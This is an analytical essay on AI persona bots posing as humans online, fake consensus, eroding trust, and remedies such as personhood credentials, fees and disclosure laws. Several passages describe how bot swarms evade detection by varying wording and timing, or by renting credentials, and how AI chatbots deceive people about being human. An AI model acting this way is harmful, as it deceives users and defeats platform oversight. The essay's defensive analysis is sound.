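Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, ran this kind of check for a single step. They had 391 British people give their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then imitated each person. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relationship to people's. No model could reproduce people's opinions unless it was told each person's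 initial opinion. Such errors could build up over ten rounds.

Models may also give in to a majority more easily than people do. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, one model's conformity rate was 33% when three other agents agreed and 70% when six did. The tasks differ too much from those in Asch's experiments on people for a direct comparison, but a simulated crowd could well reach agreement sooner than a real one.

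### Reasons to expect less

Sceptics can argue that many people may never see the personas' posts. Most Facebook users never opened the comments, and a few heavy users saw most of the Russian posts in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues accept the Russian finding but reply that relying on human staff limited the operation's speed and ability to experiment. AI removes those limits, but people still have limited time to read the posts.

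Rival operators might also cancel each other out, as the two persuaders roughly did in the simulation, but only if they were about equally strong and reached the same people. Donati and Song's Facebook experiment included posts with one supportive and one opposing comment, but their survey didn't, so the survey can't show whether opposing comments cancel out in their effect on people's attitudes.

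Readers may discount what strangers say, especially when the strangers all agree. Suppose the reader of the bypass thread thinks there is a 1% chance that one operator controls all ten accounts, and that such an operator is equally likely to support either side. The likelihood ratio then falls from 58 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Such a small suspicion matters because ten bots can agree every time, which ten independent people rarely do. Most readers won't do this calculation, but a vague sense that a thread looks too uniform would have a similar effect.

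An operator could add a few dissenting bots to make the discussion look natural. But dissent also frees people from the pressure to conform, so making the fake crowd more believable this way may also make it less influential.

Coordination can also leave statistical traces, since accounts that behave too much alike are unlikely to be independent. Swarms can vary their wording and timing to hide the coordination, and Schroeder and colleagues expect them to imitate real grassroots movements. Real people who support a cause also post in bursts and repeat each other, so a detector strict enough to catch a careful swarm might flag real supporters too.

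## What suspicion of bots does to honest communication

A personal message used to be evidence that a real person had taken trouble over it. A stranger who mentioned something from a blog had probably read the blog and spent a few minutes writing to its author. A spammer couldn't do the same for 10,000 people, because at five minutes each the messages would take 833 hours. At the prices assumed earlier, a leading language model could write all 10,000 for less than $100. Readers can therefore infer much less about the sender from a personal message, even a warm one.

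Suspicion of bots harms people who have nothing to do with them. A sincere stranger's message now looks like a bot's, so wary readers ignore both.

### Costly signals and the market for lemons

Economists call this kind of effort a costly signal. In 1973 Michael Spence explained how a signal can reveal a hidden quality if people with that quality find it easier to send. A degree can show employers that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because able students finish more easily. Careful messages worked in a similar way, since writing one to a single person took far less effort than writing them to thousands. They were never proof, because a swindler with a rich enough target could find it worthwhile to write carefully too.

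Without such signals, a market can collapse. George Akerlof illustrated this in 1970 with used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth $10,000, and half are "lemons" with hidden faults, worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $7,000 at most. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they stop selling, and only lemons remain. As the designer Frank Chimero points out, nobody has to be evil or stupid for this to happen.

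Lars Doucet's *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off* applies the argument to online conversation, where people spend time rather than money. Doucet gives the example that in the early 1990s it never occurred to him not to answer the telephone, because about 90% of calls came from someone his family knew. Spam calls changed that, and many people now ignore unknown numbers. He expects language models to do the same to forums, dating apps and social networks.

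The decline could reinforce itself. If fewer people answer strangers, some sincere strangers will decide that writing isn't worth the effort. Bots will keep writing, because an unanswered message costs their operators less than a cent. Bots will then send a larger share of the messages, which gives people even less reason to answer. The comparison with cars is limited, though, because many people enjoy posting online even if nobody replies, while the owner of a good car who fails to sell it gets only the use of it.

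### How much a personal detail proves

Suppose 10% of the friendly strangers who write to someone are bots, so the odds that a given stranger is human are 9 to 1. If the stranger mentions a personal detail that is 20 times as likely to come from a human as from a bot, the detail multiplies those odds by 20, to 180 to 1. Now suppose 60% of the strangers are bots and the detail is only twice as likely to come from a human. The odds start at 2 to 3, and the detail raises them to only 4 to 3.

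| Share of strangers who are bots | Detail 20 times likelier from a human | Detail twice as likely from a human |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 to 1 (99%) | 18 to 1 (95%) |
| 60% | 13 to 1 (93%) | 4 to 3 (57%) |

Either change alone would leave the reader fairly confident that the stranger was human. But the two are likely to happen together, because the same technology makes bots more numerous and better at mentioning personal details.

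Whether to answer also depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that the stranger is human, *b* the reader's gain from a real contact, and *c* the loss from engaging with a bot. Answering is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

This has the same form as Herley's rule for scammers, but here the recipient decides who is worth talking to. If answering a bot harms the reader three times as much as answering a person benefits them, the reader should answer only when the chance that the stranger is human is above 75%. The chance is that high in three of the four cases in the table, but not in the last. Out of 100 strangers in that last case, the reader would avoid 43 bots and ignore 57 people. The reader benefits from this policy, but the calculation leaves out what those 57 people lose.

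The threshold would fall if bots did less harm. Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that the better chatbots are as friends and debating partners, the more people could gain from them. If talking to a bot were as good as talking to a person, *c* would be zero and people would have no reason to screen strangers. That seems unlikely for persona bots, whose operators usually want something from the conversation.

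Readers also have to guess how common bots are. In a poll by Talker Research, the average respondent believed that 55% of their online interactions were with AI. That figure presumably includes customer service, so it doesn't estimate how many friendly strangers are bots. But someone who overestimates the share of bots will ignore more real people than they should under the rule.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

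The best measurements of a lost signal come from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short pieces of work. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application included a price and a short written proposal.

A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they fitted the job. For example, proposals earned points for showing that the applicant had read the details and understood the task. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for being tailored to the job. The researchers also measured how long workers took to apply after opening the job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

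The longer a worker spent on a proposal, the more tailored it tended to be, even when the researchers compared proposals by the same worker. Among workers who got the job, each extra point on the tailoring score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. In the last four months of the data, the score no longer predicted the rating.

The table shows how much employers valued proposals and reputation. Each figure is the price cut that would have improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation increase (a typical difference between applicants) in that measure.

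| What the applicant had more of | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring in the proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation on the platform | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers paid less attention to the differences. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer to write scored lower, so a good proposal was no longer a sign of effort.

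Other changes could explain part of the decline. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so employers may have read each one less carefully. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting only the applications that employers probably considered. The timing also suggests that language models contributed, since proposals began to lose their influence soon after ChatGPT came out and lost more after the platform introduced its tool.

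Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, while average wages fell by 5%. These figures are a model's predictions for a more extreme case than the real market, where employers still gave proposals some weight.

The applicants were also people, some of whom used AI to write. The study therefore shows that effort became weaker evidence of ability, but it didn't test whether readers stopped treating effort as evidence that the writer was human.

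In a 2019 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts, based on the hosts' profiles. People distrusted hosts whose profiles they thought an AI had written, but only when they believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. If this also applies to social media, suspicion will do the most harm where bots and people mix, as they do on any large network.

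### People taken for bots

Accusing people of being bots was common well before bots could argue. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected 22 million English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". They trained a language model to pick out the accusations and found more than nine million.

Until 2016, people mostly used the word "bot" for accounts that seemed automated, such as those that repeated the same greeting or sent standard answers to customers' complaints. The words most closely associated with it then included "software" and "script", but from 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations of being a bot concerned political disputes, over subjects such as vaccines and the US election. Among American pairs of accuser and accused whose politics the researchers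 could estimate, left-leaning users most often accused right-leaning ones.

The researchers also used Botometer, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, to check 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused of being bots. Most scored low. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to have somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.23), but from 2017 the relationship almost disappeared (0.08). Botometer makes mistakes, and it may have missed the more human-like bots of later years. But the change in vocabulary suggests that many accusers no longer meant "bot" literally.

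Some people do seem to believe these accusations. In *Disagree?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2021), 151 people judged whether each of 24 Twitter accounts belonged to a human or a bot. Only participants who knew more about bots or used social media more tended to suspect accounts they disagreed with, although the researchers had expected this of participants in general. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm what they already thought. Teaching people about bots could therefore make some of them more suspicious of their opponents without making them better at finding bots.

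A real campaign can discredit sincere people who share its views, as an example from Alexander shows. He says that Israel recruits volunteers to support it in comment sections, and that he knows this only because people accuse every pro-Israel commenter of being one of them. Persona bots could discredit their own side in the same way. Real supporters of a policy would find it harder to get their opponents to listen once those opponents knew that some of its supporters were bots.

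Outside politics, the accusations can be more personal. *RealityTest* (2026) lists Reddit threads in which people wonder whether they are talking to a bot, including one titled "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me". The researchers searched for such threads, so the list can't show how often this happens. Doucet worries that men on dating apps become so used to fake women that they are hostile to real ones.

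Writing style can also lead to false accusations. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an old OpenAI detector, built for GPT-2, flagged posts in Reddit forums about autism as AI-generated more often than posts elsewhere. The researchers assumed that autistic people had written these posts, and newer detectors may behave differently. But human readers who look for formal or repetitive language could make the same mistake.

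*Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes book reviewers who similarly used "AI-generated" as a criticism of two books that could not have contained text by language models. The paper treats an accusation as more credible when several reviewers make it independently. For four of the books that drew accusations from several people, reviewers also cited evidence such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist.

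This seems to contradict the Twitter study, in which extra accusers meant little after 2016. The results probably differ because the accusers had different motives. Someone who bought a gardening book has little reason to call it AI-generated unless something looks wrong, while everyone on one side of a political argument has the same reason to dismiss the other side. If ten opponents call an account a bot, their judgements are therefore not independent.

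### The liar's dividend

Public awareness of fakes can also help wrongdoers, who can claim that the evidence against them is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022.

Participants read or watched a report of an offensive or embarrassing remark that a real politician had made. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, all of whom had left office. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. In that statement, the politician either stressed how hard it had become to know what was true or blamed opponents.

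Among participants who had read about the scandal, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. The claims raised support among members of both parties, even when the politician belonged to the opposing party.

Politicians' false claims that real evidence was fake were much less effective when the evidence was video. Only one of four tests found an increase in support for the politician. In that test, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, the politician blamed opponents. These tests predate today's AI-generated video, so a politician who called a genuine recording fake might have more success now.

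It is less certain that the politicians benefited from public worry about fakes. In the remaining experiment, claiming that a story was fake worked 0.10 standard deviations better than apologising. But it beat a plain denial by only 0.06, which could be due to chance. The dividend may be little more than the usual benefit of denying a scandal, which politicians did long before anyone worried about AI.

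The claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, although one false claim may be too few to do so. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the politicians' gains.

Persona bots could extend the liar's dividend to online comments and private messages. A politician facing thousands of angry comments could say they came from bots, and someone who regretted a private message could say that a bot had imitated them. Both would be denying text, which was the easiest kind of evidence to deny in the experiments. But nobody in those experiments claimed that a crowd of critics was fake, so the size of this effect is unknown.

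### Lost friendships and logging off

Some of the most serious predicted losses would be hard to measure. Alexander expected to ignore more strangers like the woman whose friend request he almost blocked. He also expected to become more reluctant to debate strangers in comment sections or befriend people he knew only from a name and a picture.

Alexander added that this "might not be a strong effect". People would dislike it, and they and the social media companies would look for ways around it. He thought it might matter only in marginal cases like hers. The effect is hard to check because a friendship that never starts leaves no record, and neither person knows what they have missed.

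Doucet predicts a more visible change, the "Great Logging Off". He expects large open networks to decline as people move to private groups and invitation-only communities or go offline. He also expects some people to become more absorbed in the internet than ever, and says he has "no idea" whether all this will happen.

Surveys give some support to the idea that people are becoming more cautious:

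- A survey of 2,250 social media users in the United States, Britain and Australia found that 66% had become more selective about what they engaged with, according to Rallies' *Sprout Social Survey*. In addition, 88% said that AI video tools had eroded their trust in news on social media.
- Some people in a survey covered by Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reported posting less personal content or removing old posts. One had received a call that imitated a familiar voice, and no longer trusted voice messages immediately.
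- Public First's *Is the internet starting to feel less human?* reports that 55% of British adults said they had encountered bots, synthetic media or deepfakes in the past year.

The surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and Sprout Social sells tools for managing social media. People who say they are more selective may be ignoring junk rather than other people. The surveys don't show how much people's conversations have declined.

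General measures of trust are even harder to interpret. GIJN's *Unsettled Time* (2026) reports that fewer than four in ten people surveyed for the Reuters Institute's latest Digital News Report trusted the news they saw. But trust was already low before persona bots became practical. In the comparison groups of the liar's dividend experiments, 23–33% of Americans said they trusted the media.

Some users of Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, suspect that other commenters are bots. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes one user complaining, "We're in a loop of AIs commenting on AIs." Others became suspicious because the comments under a video were so alike. Yet all these people were still commenting, and some joked about being bots themselves. Suspicion doesn't necessarily make people leave, although people who use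 an app for AI-generated videos may mind bots less than most people do.

Evidence from behaviour also gives reason to doubt a general retreat. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities where people ask for information with other Reddit communities and found that requests for help did not fall, although people could now ask a chatbot instead. The researchers also ran AI detectors on 223,775 comments. By one detector's estimate, machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in the help-seeking communities relative to the others.

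That comparison would miss a change that affected all of Reddit equally, such as a general loss of trust in strangers. Asking how to fix a tap is also less risky than arguing about politics or looking for a partner, so people may withdraw from the riskier conversations first. But if fear of bots had already driven many people away from asking strangers for help in particular, some sign of it should have appeared in the study's results.

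### Accurate distrust and where trust goes instead

Some distrust is justified, because users of r/changemyview did argue with bots during the Zurich experiment, and people in the Turing tests often mistook machines for humans. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI-detection company Pangram that 41% of LinkedIn posts show signs of AI generation. Real people presumably used AI to write many of those posts, so a reader who correctly suspects that AI wrote a post could still be wrong to conclude that no person posted it.

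Distrust does more good when it is selective. Suppose a reader gets messages from 90 people and 10 bots and starts ignoring half of them at random. The reader now ignores 45 people along with five bots, and the remaining messages are no more trustworthy. If the reader ignored eight of the bots and only nine of the people, 98% of the remaining messages would come from humans. When a survey records only a fall in trust, researchers can't tell which of these changes occurred.

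People may also move their trust elsewhere rather than lose it. Doucet notes that markets for lemons can recover, as the used-car market did through vehicle history reports and inspections by buyers' own mechanics. Online, the equivalent might be an author's established name or an introduction from a friend. Page One Power's *What's Real Anymore?*, a survey of 1,000 Americans, found that named human authors were becoming an important sign of trustworthiness, though Page One Power is a marketing agency with an interest in what makes content credible.

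The Freelancer.com data provide firmer evidence of such a shift, because employers relied more on reputation as they relied less on proposals. But reputation was a poor substitute, since the researchers estimate that what employers could see about workers, including their reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability before ChatGPT. Reputation also doesn't help workers who haven't earned one yet, and 84% of those who applied after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the platform. Newcomers could once make up for some of that disadvantage by spending an extra minute or two on a proposal.

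## Verification, payment and disclosure as remedies

A sincere newcomer with no reputation needs another way to show that they are human. Platforms can remove bots, check that account holders are human, or charge for accounts, and lawmakers can require disclosure when an account is a bot.

Alexander expected such measures to appear if people needed them. He argued that social media companies would have every reason to take drastic action, and users would accept it, before the internet got bad enough to make people log off. He thought CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software, might keep working for a while. If they failed, Google or Facebook could vouch for anyone whose account had years of normal-looking messages, and if nothing else worked, sites could charge users.

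*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI could solve CAPTCHAs by the year after they were introduced. An account's age is also weaker evidence than it used to be that the user is genuine, since scammers apparently stockpile dormant accounts, although years of messages are still better evidence than age alone.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that companies' incentives to control bots are as strong as Alexander thought. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users who can't recognise bots won't leave because of them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect platforms to limit bots to a level users will tolerate. Events in March 2026 fit Alexander's view better. Digg, a Reddit competitor, shut down after failing to contain its bots (PYMNTS, *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*), and Reddit announced new checks the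 same month.

### Detection by behaviour

Text is the easiest part of a persona bot to change. Suppose 200 accounts each post a different, sensible comment about a proposed bypass. No single comment looks suspicious, but the platform can see when the accounts registered, when they are active and which devices or connections they share. If all 200 registered in the same week through the same few connections, they are unlikely to belong to 200 unrelated people.

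Some accounts post nothing that a text classifier could flag. Meta points out that dormant accounts don't post at all, and that the fake charity pages it removed asked for donations without posting a link that a scanner would catch. Looking at behaviour also means the platform doesn't have to decide what is true. Meta removes influence networks for coordinating under false identities, whatever they post.

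Every influence network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form. Meta says it found them through their behaviour, technical traces and the connections between accounts, and that this approach still works. It says defenders have a real advantage, but that it is "likely not indefinite".

Meta has an interest in saying so, because it develops AI models and because advertisers and governments judge it partly by how well it controls fake accounts. Adler and colleagues noted that nobody had a standard way to measure how many accounts AI runs, and suggested independent auditors. Schroeder and colleagues want continuous monitoring with public audits, which might be enforced by removing uncooperative platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They warn that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes.

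Operators whose accounts are removed often come back. The Doppelganger campaign stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026, then returned in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary before its election. Meta concedes that removals usually displace an operation rather than end it, though they make it more expensive to run.

Detectors can also flag real campaigners, so Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to promptly tell flagged account holders and let them contest the flag.

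### How a personhood credential works

Proof of personhood gives people a credential that bots can't get. Adler and 31 co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and elsewhere base their proposal on AI's inability to turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

1. **Enrolment.** A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office, with evidence that depends on having been somewhere in person. A passport would do. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential.
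2. **Storage.** The issuer sends a credential to the person's phone and keeps as little information about its holder as possible.
3. **Use.** When a website asks for proof, the phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. **Counting.** The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. It can therefore limit each person to one account, or a few, and refuse to readmit someone it has banned.
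5. **Renewal.** The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm it from time to time, so that a stolen or sold one stops working.

The fourth step may seem to conflict with the third, since the website has to recognise a returning person without knowing who it is. One common solution is to compute the pseudonym from a secret number *s* in the credential and the name of the site:

pseudonym = *f*(*s*, site).

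The function *f* always gives the same result for the same inputs, so a user who registers twice at the same site gets the same pseudonym both times. A different site's name produces an unrelated pseudonym, and nobody can work out *s* from either one. Even with the issuer's help, two sites that compared their records could not tell that they had the same user.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but a person can get credentials from more than one issuer. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution can shut someone out of the internet. If a site accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, an operator with 1,000 personas would still need the credentials of at least 200 people.

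A credential that limits how many accounts one person can have, and makes bans last, would make consensus much harder to fake. It would do less about a single account that poses as a friend, because someone could still register one account honestly and let a language model run it. The credential also doesn't show who its holder is, so it would not expose an account that imitates a particular activist.

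### World ID, Reddit and other checks in use

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from a company that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they haven't enrolled before. World announced six million sign-ups in July 2024. Its app is now available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, lists Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder among the services connecting to World ID.

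World ID became generally available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, says it compares the image from the Orb with a new selfie and frames from the video call. If they match, a "Human" badge appears on the caller's picture. A check lasts 24 hours, which the employer can extend to as long as 30 days. The system is meant to catch deepfakes, in which AI puts someone else's face on a caller. It can't verify people this way in a written discussion, because there is no face to compare.

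Under a policy announced in March 2026, Reddit asks for proof that a human is behind an account only when something seems "fishy", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Posting speed and patterns of activity can trigger the request. The user then responds with Face ID or a passkey, a login key that a phone or computer stores and its owner unlocks. Reddit was also considering World ID. It may restrict accounts that fail the check.

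These checks establish different things.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Face ID or passkey | Someone unlocked a device | Whether the same person has other accounts |
| World ID | A distinct person enrolled at an Orb | Whether that person writes the messages |
| Government ID | The holder's legal identity, if the document is genuine | Whether that person writes the messages |
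| Paid account | Somebody paid | Whether the payer is one person with many accounts |

Reddit's check doesn't show how many different people are behind a group of accounts, so it isn't proof of personhood in the full sense. It would probably not have stopped the Zurich team, because the researchers running the bots could have passed the check themselves. Reddit also doesn't plan to remove posts that real people write with AI. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, calls such writing annoying but expects it to become part of how people communicate.

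### Rented credentials

People have a reason to sell any credential that is worth having. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots. Requiring renewal makes a rented credential less useful, and limiting the number of accounts per credential stops an operator from using one person's credential to open an unlimited number of accounts.

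In the earlier cost estimate, 20,000 conversations took 4,000 accounts at $1 each. Suppose having to rent a credential for each account raises the cost per account to $20. The accounts then cost $80,000 instead of $4,000, and each of the 240 lasting supporters costs about $345 instead of $28. The operator also has to find 4,000 people willing to rent out their credentials, or 800 if each person has credentials from five issuers. A rich sponsor might still pay, but many others would not, and a scheme involving hundreds of people is hard to keep secret.

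An issuer could also create fraudulent credentials for its own purposes, a possibility Adler and colleagues consider. This matters particularly for governments, which are natural issuers and also run many of the known influence operations. A website could refuse credentials from a government it distrusts, but that would also shut out the country's honest citizens unless they had another issuer.

### Exclusion and the loss of anonymity

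About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. If websites required credentials, these people would lose access to conversations they can join now. Making credentials optional would let them still take part, but readers might treat unverified accounts as bots. A hostile government could also silence critics by refusing to issue them credentials.

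World ID has tried to reach more people by giving them cryptocurrency when they enrol. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because the tokens had induced people to consent. The Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion that October. In 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had ordered World to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". World now offers to put Orbs in offices, where employees may find it harder to refuse a request from their employer than an offer of tokens.

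Alexander was more afraid that companies and governments would use the bots as an excuse to take away people's privacy than that nothing would stop the bots. Adler and colleagues share this concern and cite a 2024 Chinese proposal to link online activity to legal identities. Their credential is meant to limit bots without surveillance. Whether it does depends on which checks websites adopt, since a company may prefer one that is easier to use and reveals more about the user.

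Huffman says Reddit wants to confirm that there is a person behind an account without learning who. But age-verification laws may require it to ask for identification in Britain, Australia and some American states, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). In October, Reddit said it would stop letting people browse without logging in, partly to curb automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Accounts don't need real names, so the login requirement is much milder than what Alexander feared. Still, people who used to read anonymously will now leave a record under an account. Any demand for identity documents would come from laws meant to protect children, which Alexander's argument didn't consider.

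Schroeder and colleagues note that real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and they favour letting people verify themselves and then post anonymously. But dissidents would have to trust the cryptography to protect their identity, and those who can't check it may keep quiet even if the system is perfectly private.

### Charging the sender

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making email take more work to send by requiring the sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. The puzzle would depend on the message and the recipient, so the sender could not reuse a solution, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly.

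If the puzzle takes ten seconds, someone who sends 20 emails a day would use 200 seconds of computing time and never notice. One computer could send at most 8,640 emails a day, so sending a million in a day would take 116 computers. But at an assumed five cents an hour for computing time, a million puzzles would cost only about $139. At the prices assumed earlier, writing a million opening messages would cost about $170 with a cheap language model and about $9,000 with a leading one. The puzzle would be a real expense for an operator using the cheap model but would hardly matter to one using the leading model. A harder puzzle would cost operators more, but it would also slow down honest people with old phones.

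Charging money is simpler. Alexander suggested paid accounts, and argued that an operator could afford one account but not one for each of the thousands of people it wanted to reach. Moderators would notice a single account writing to thousands. Together, the fee and the moderators put a price on each message. If an account costs $8 a month and moderators would stop it from writing to more than 20 strangers a day, it can send 600 messages in a 30-day month, at about 1.3 cents each. The table applies this calculation to three invented senders.

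| Sender | Messages to strangers in a month | Accounts needed | Fees | What the result is worth to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 20 | 1 | $8 | Some conversation |
| Junk-mail seller | 1,000,000 | 1,667 | $13,336 | $3,000 |
| Political sponsor | 1,000,000 | 1,667 | $13,336 | $100,000 |

The fees would deter the seller but not the sponsor. In the earlier example, a million private messages produced 240 lasting supporters at about $66 each, and the fees would add about $56 per supporter. Real sponsors already spend such sums. Meta removed a network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, that had spent around $21,400 on advertisements, enough to cover the fees in the table for about a month and a half.

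Alexander was therefore right that fees stop indiscriminate messaging, but wrong that an operator can't pay for thousands of accounts. Fees are even less effective against bots that reply in public, because one payment lets an account reach everyone who reads the thread.

A fee high enough to deter the bots' sponsor would drive away ordinary people first. Adler and colleagues object that payments burden people with low incomes most and still don't stop the most profitable abuses. Philosophy Bear had made a similar complaint about fees and democracy. Schroeder and colleagues suggest only "symbolic" subscription fees, which would keep out the cheapest botnets at little cost to anyone else. Even a small payment usually leaves a record of who paid, so users also lose some anonymity.

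### Whether a label weakens persuasion

A disclosure rule lets bots take part as long as they identify themselves as bots. Whether this protects anyone depends on what people do once they know they are dealing with a bot.

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on written arguments in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share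 it.

In 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues found something similar for conversations. Their chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about as effectively when people believed they were talking to a human expert as when they knew it was an AI. Both results fit the election experiments, in which people changed their minds even though they knew an AI was trying to persuade them.

A label can still affect people before the argument starts. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company called more than 6,200 customers to offer them loans. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were machines sold as well as skilled employees. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less sympathetic.

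The results probably differ because the customers could hang up, unlike people taking a survey. If a label cut conversations by 80%, the 20,000 in the earlier example would become 4,000, and the 240 lasting supporters would become 48, even if the label didn't affect anyone who kept talking. The 80% figure comes from sales calls with older technology. Many people have since become used to talking to chatbots, so the drop might now be smaller.

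An "AI" label also leaves out who is paying for the bot, which may be what the listener most wants to know. Given the research on sponsored content, a bot that said "I am an AI working for this candidate" might lose more influence than one that said only "I am an AI".

### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest rule. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, sound and video, and visible disclosure of deepfakes. It also requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's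 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. The proposed delay did not cover the rule on telling people they are talking to an AI, which matters most for persona bots.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California into thinking it is human, but only if the aim is to deceive that person about the message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law probably doesn't cover a persona bot that argues about immigration without trying to influence a vote or sell something. In 2025 legislators considered a broader bill, AB 410, which would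 require bots to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. A separate California law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires a clear notice wherever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human.

American federal law generally requires callers to get a person's consent before using an AI-generated voice on the phone. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that such a voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. The ruling followed calls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in the primary. The Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. It also proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. Neither the ruling nor the proposal covers written messages on social media.

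### Why labels bind honest operators first

The New Hampshire consultant was an American whom investigators could identify and fine. A foreign agency that runs bots through contractors has little to fear from a California court. The agency is already breaking the platform's rules by using false identities, and a label would reveal the bots it wants to hide. A bank with a customer-service chatbot will add the label because it is easy to find, has a reputation to protect and has lawyers to advise it.

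Reddit's labels for automated accounts work the same way. Since 31 March 2026, the profiles of these accounts have carried an "[App]" label, which developers can get by registering their bots, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The label helps people recognise useful software, such as a bot that enforces a forum's rules, but the operator of a persona bot has no reason to register.

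Partial labelling could even help dishonest operators. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more inclined to believe the false headlines without them. If most honest operators labelled their bots, readers might similarly assume that an unlabelled account was human.

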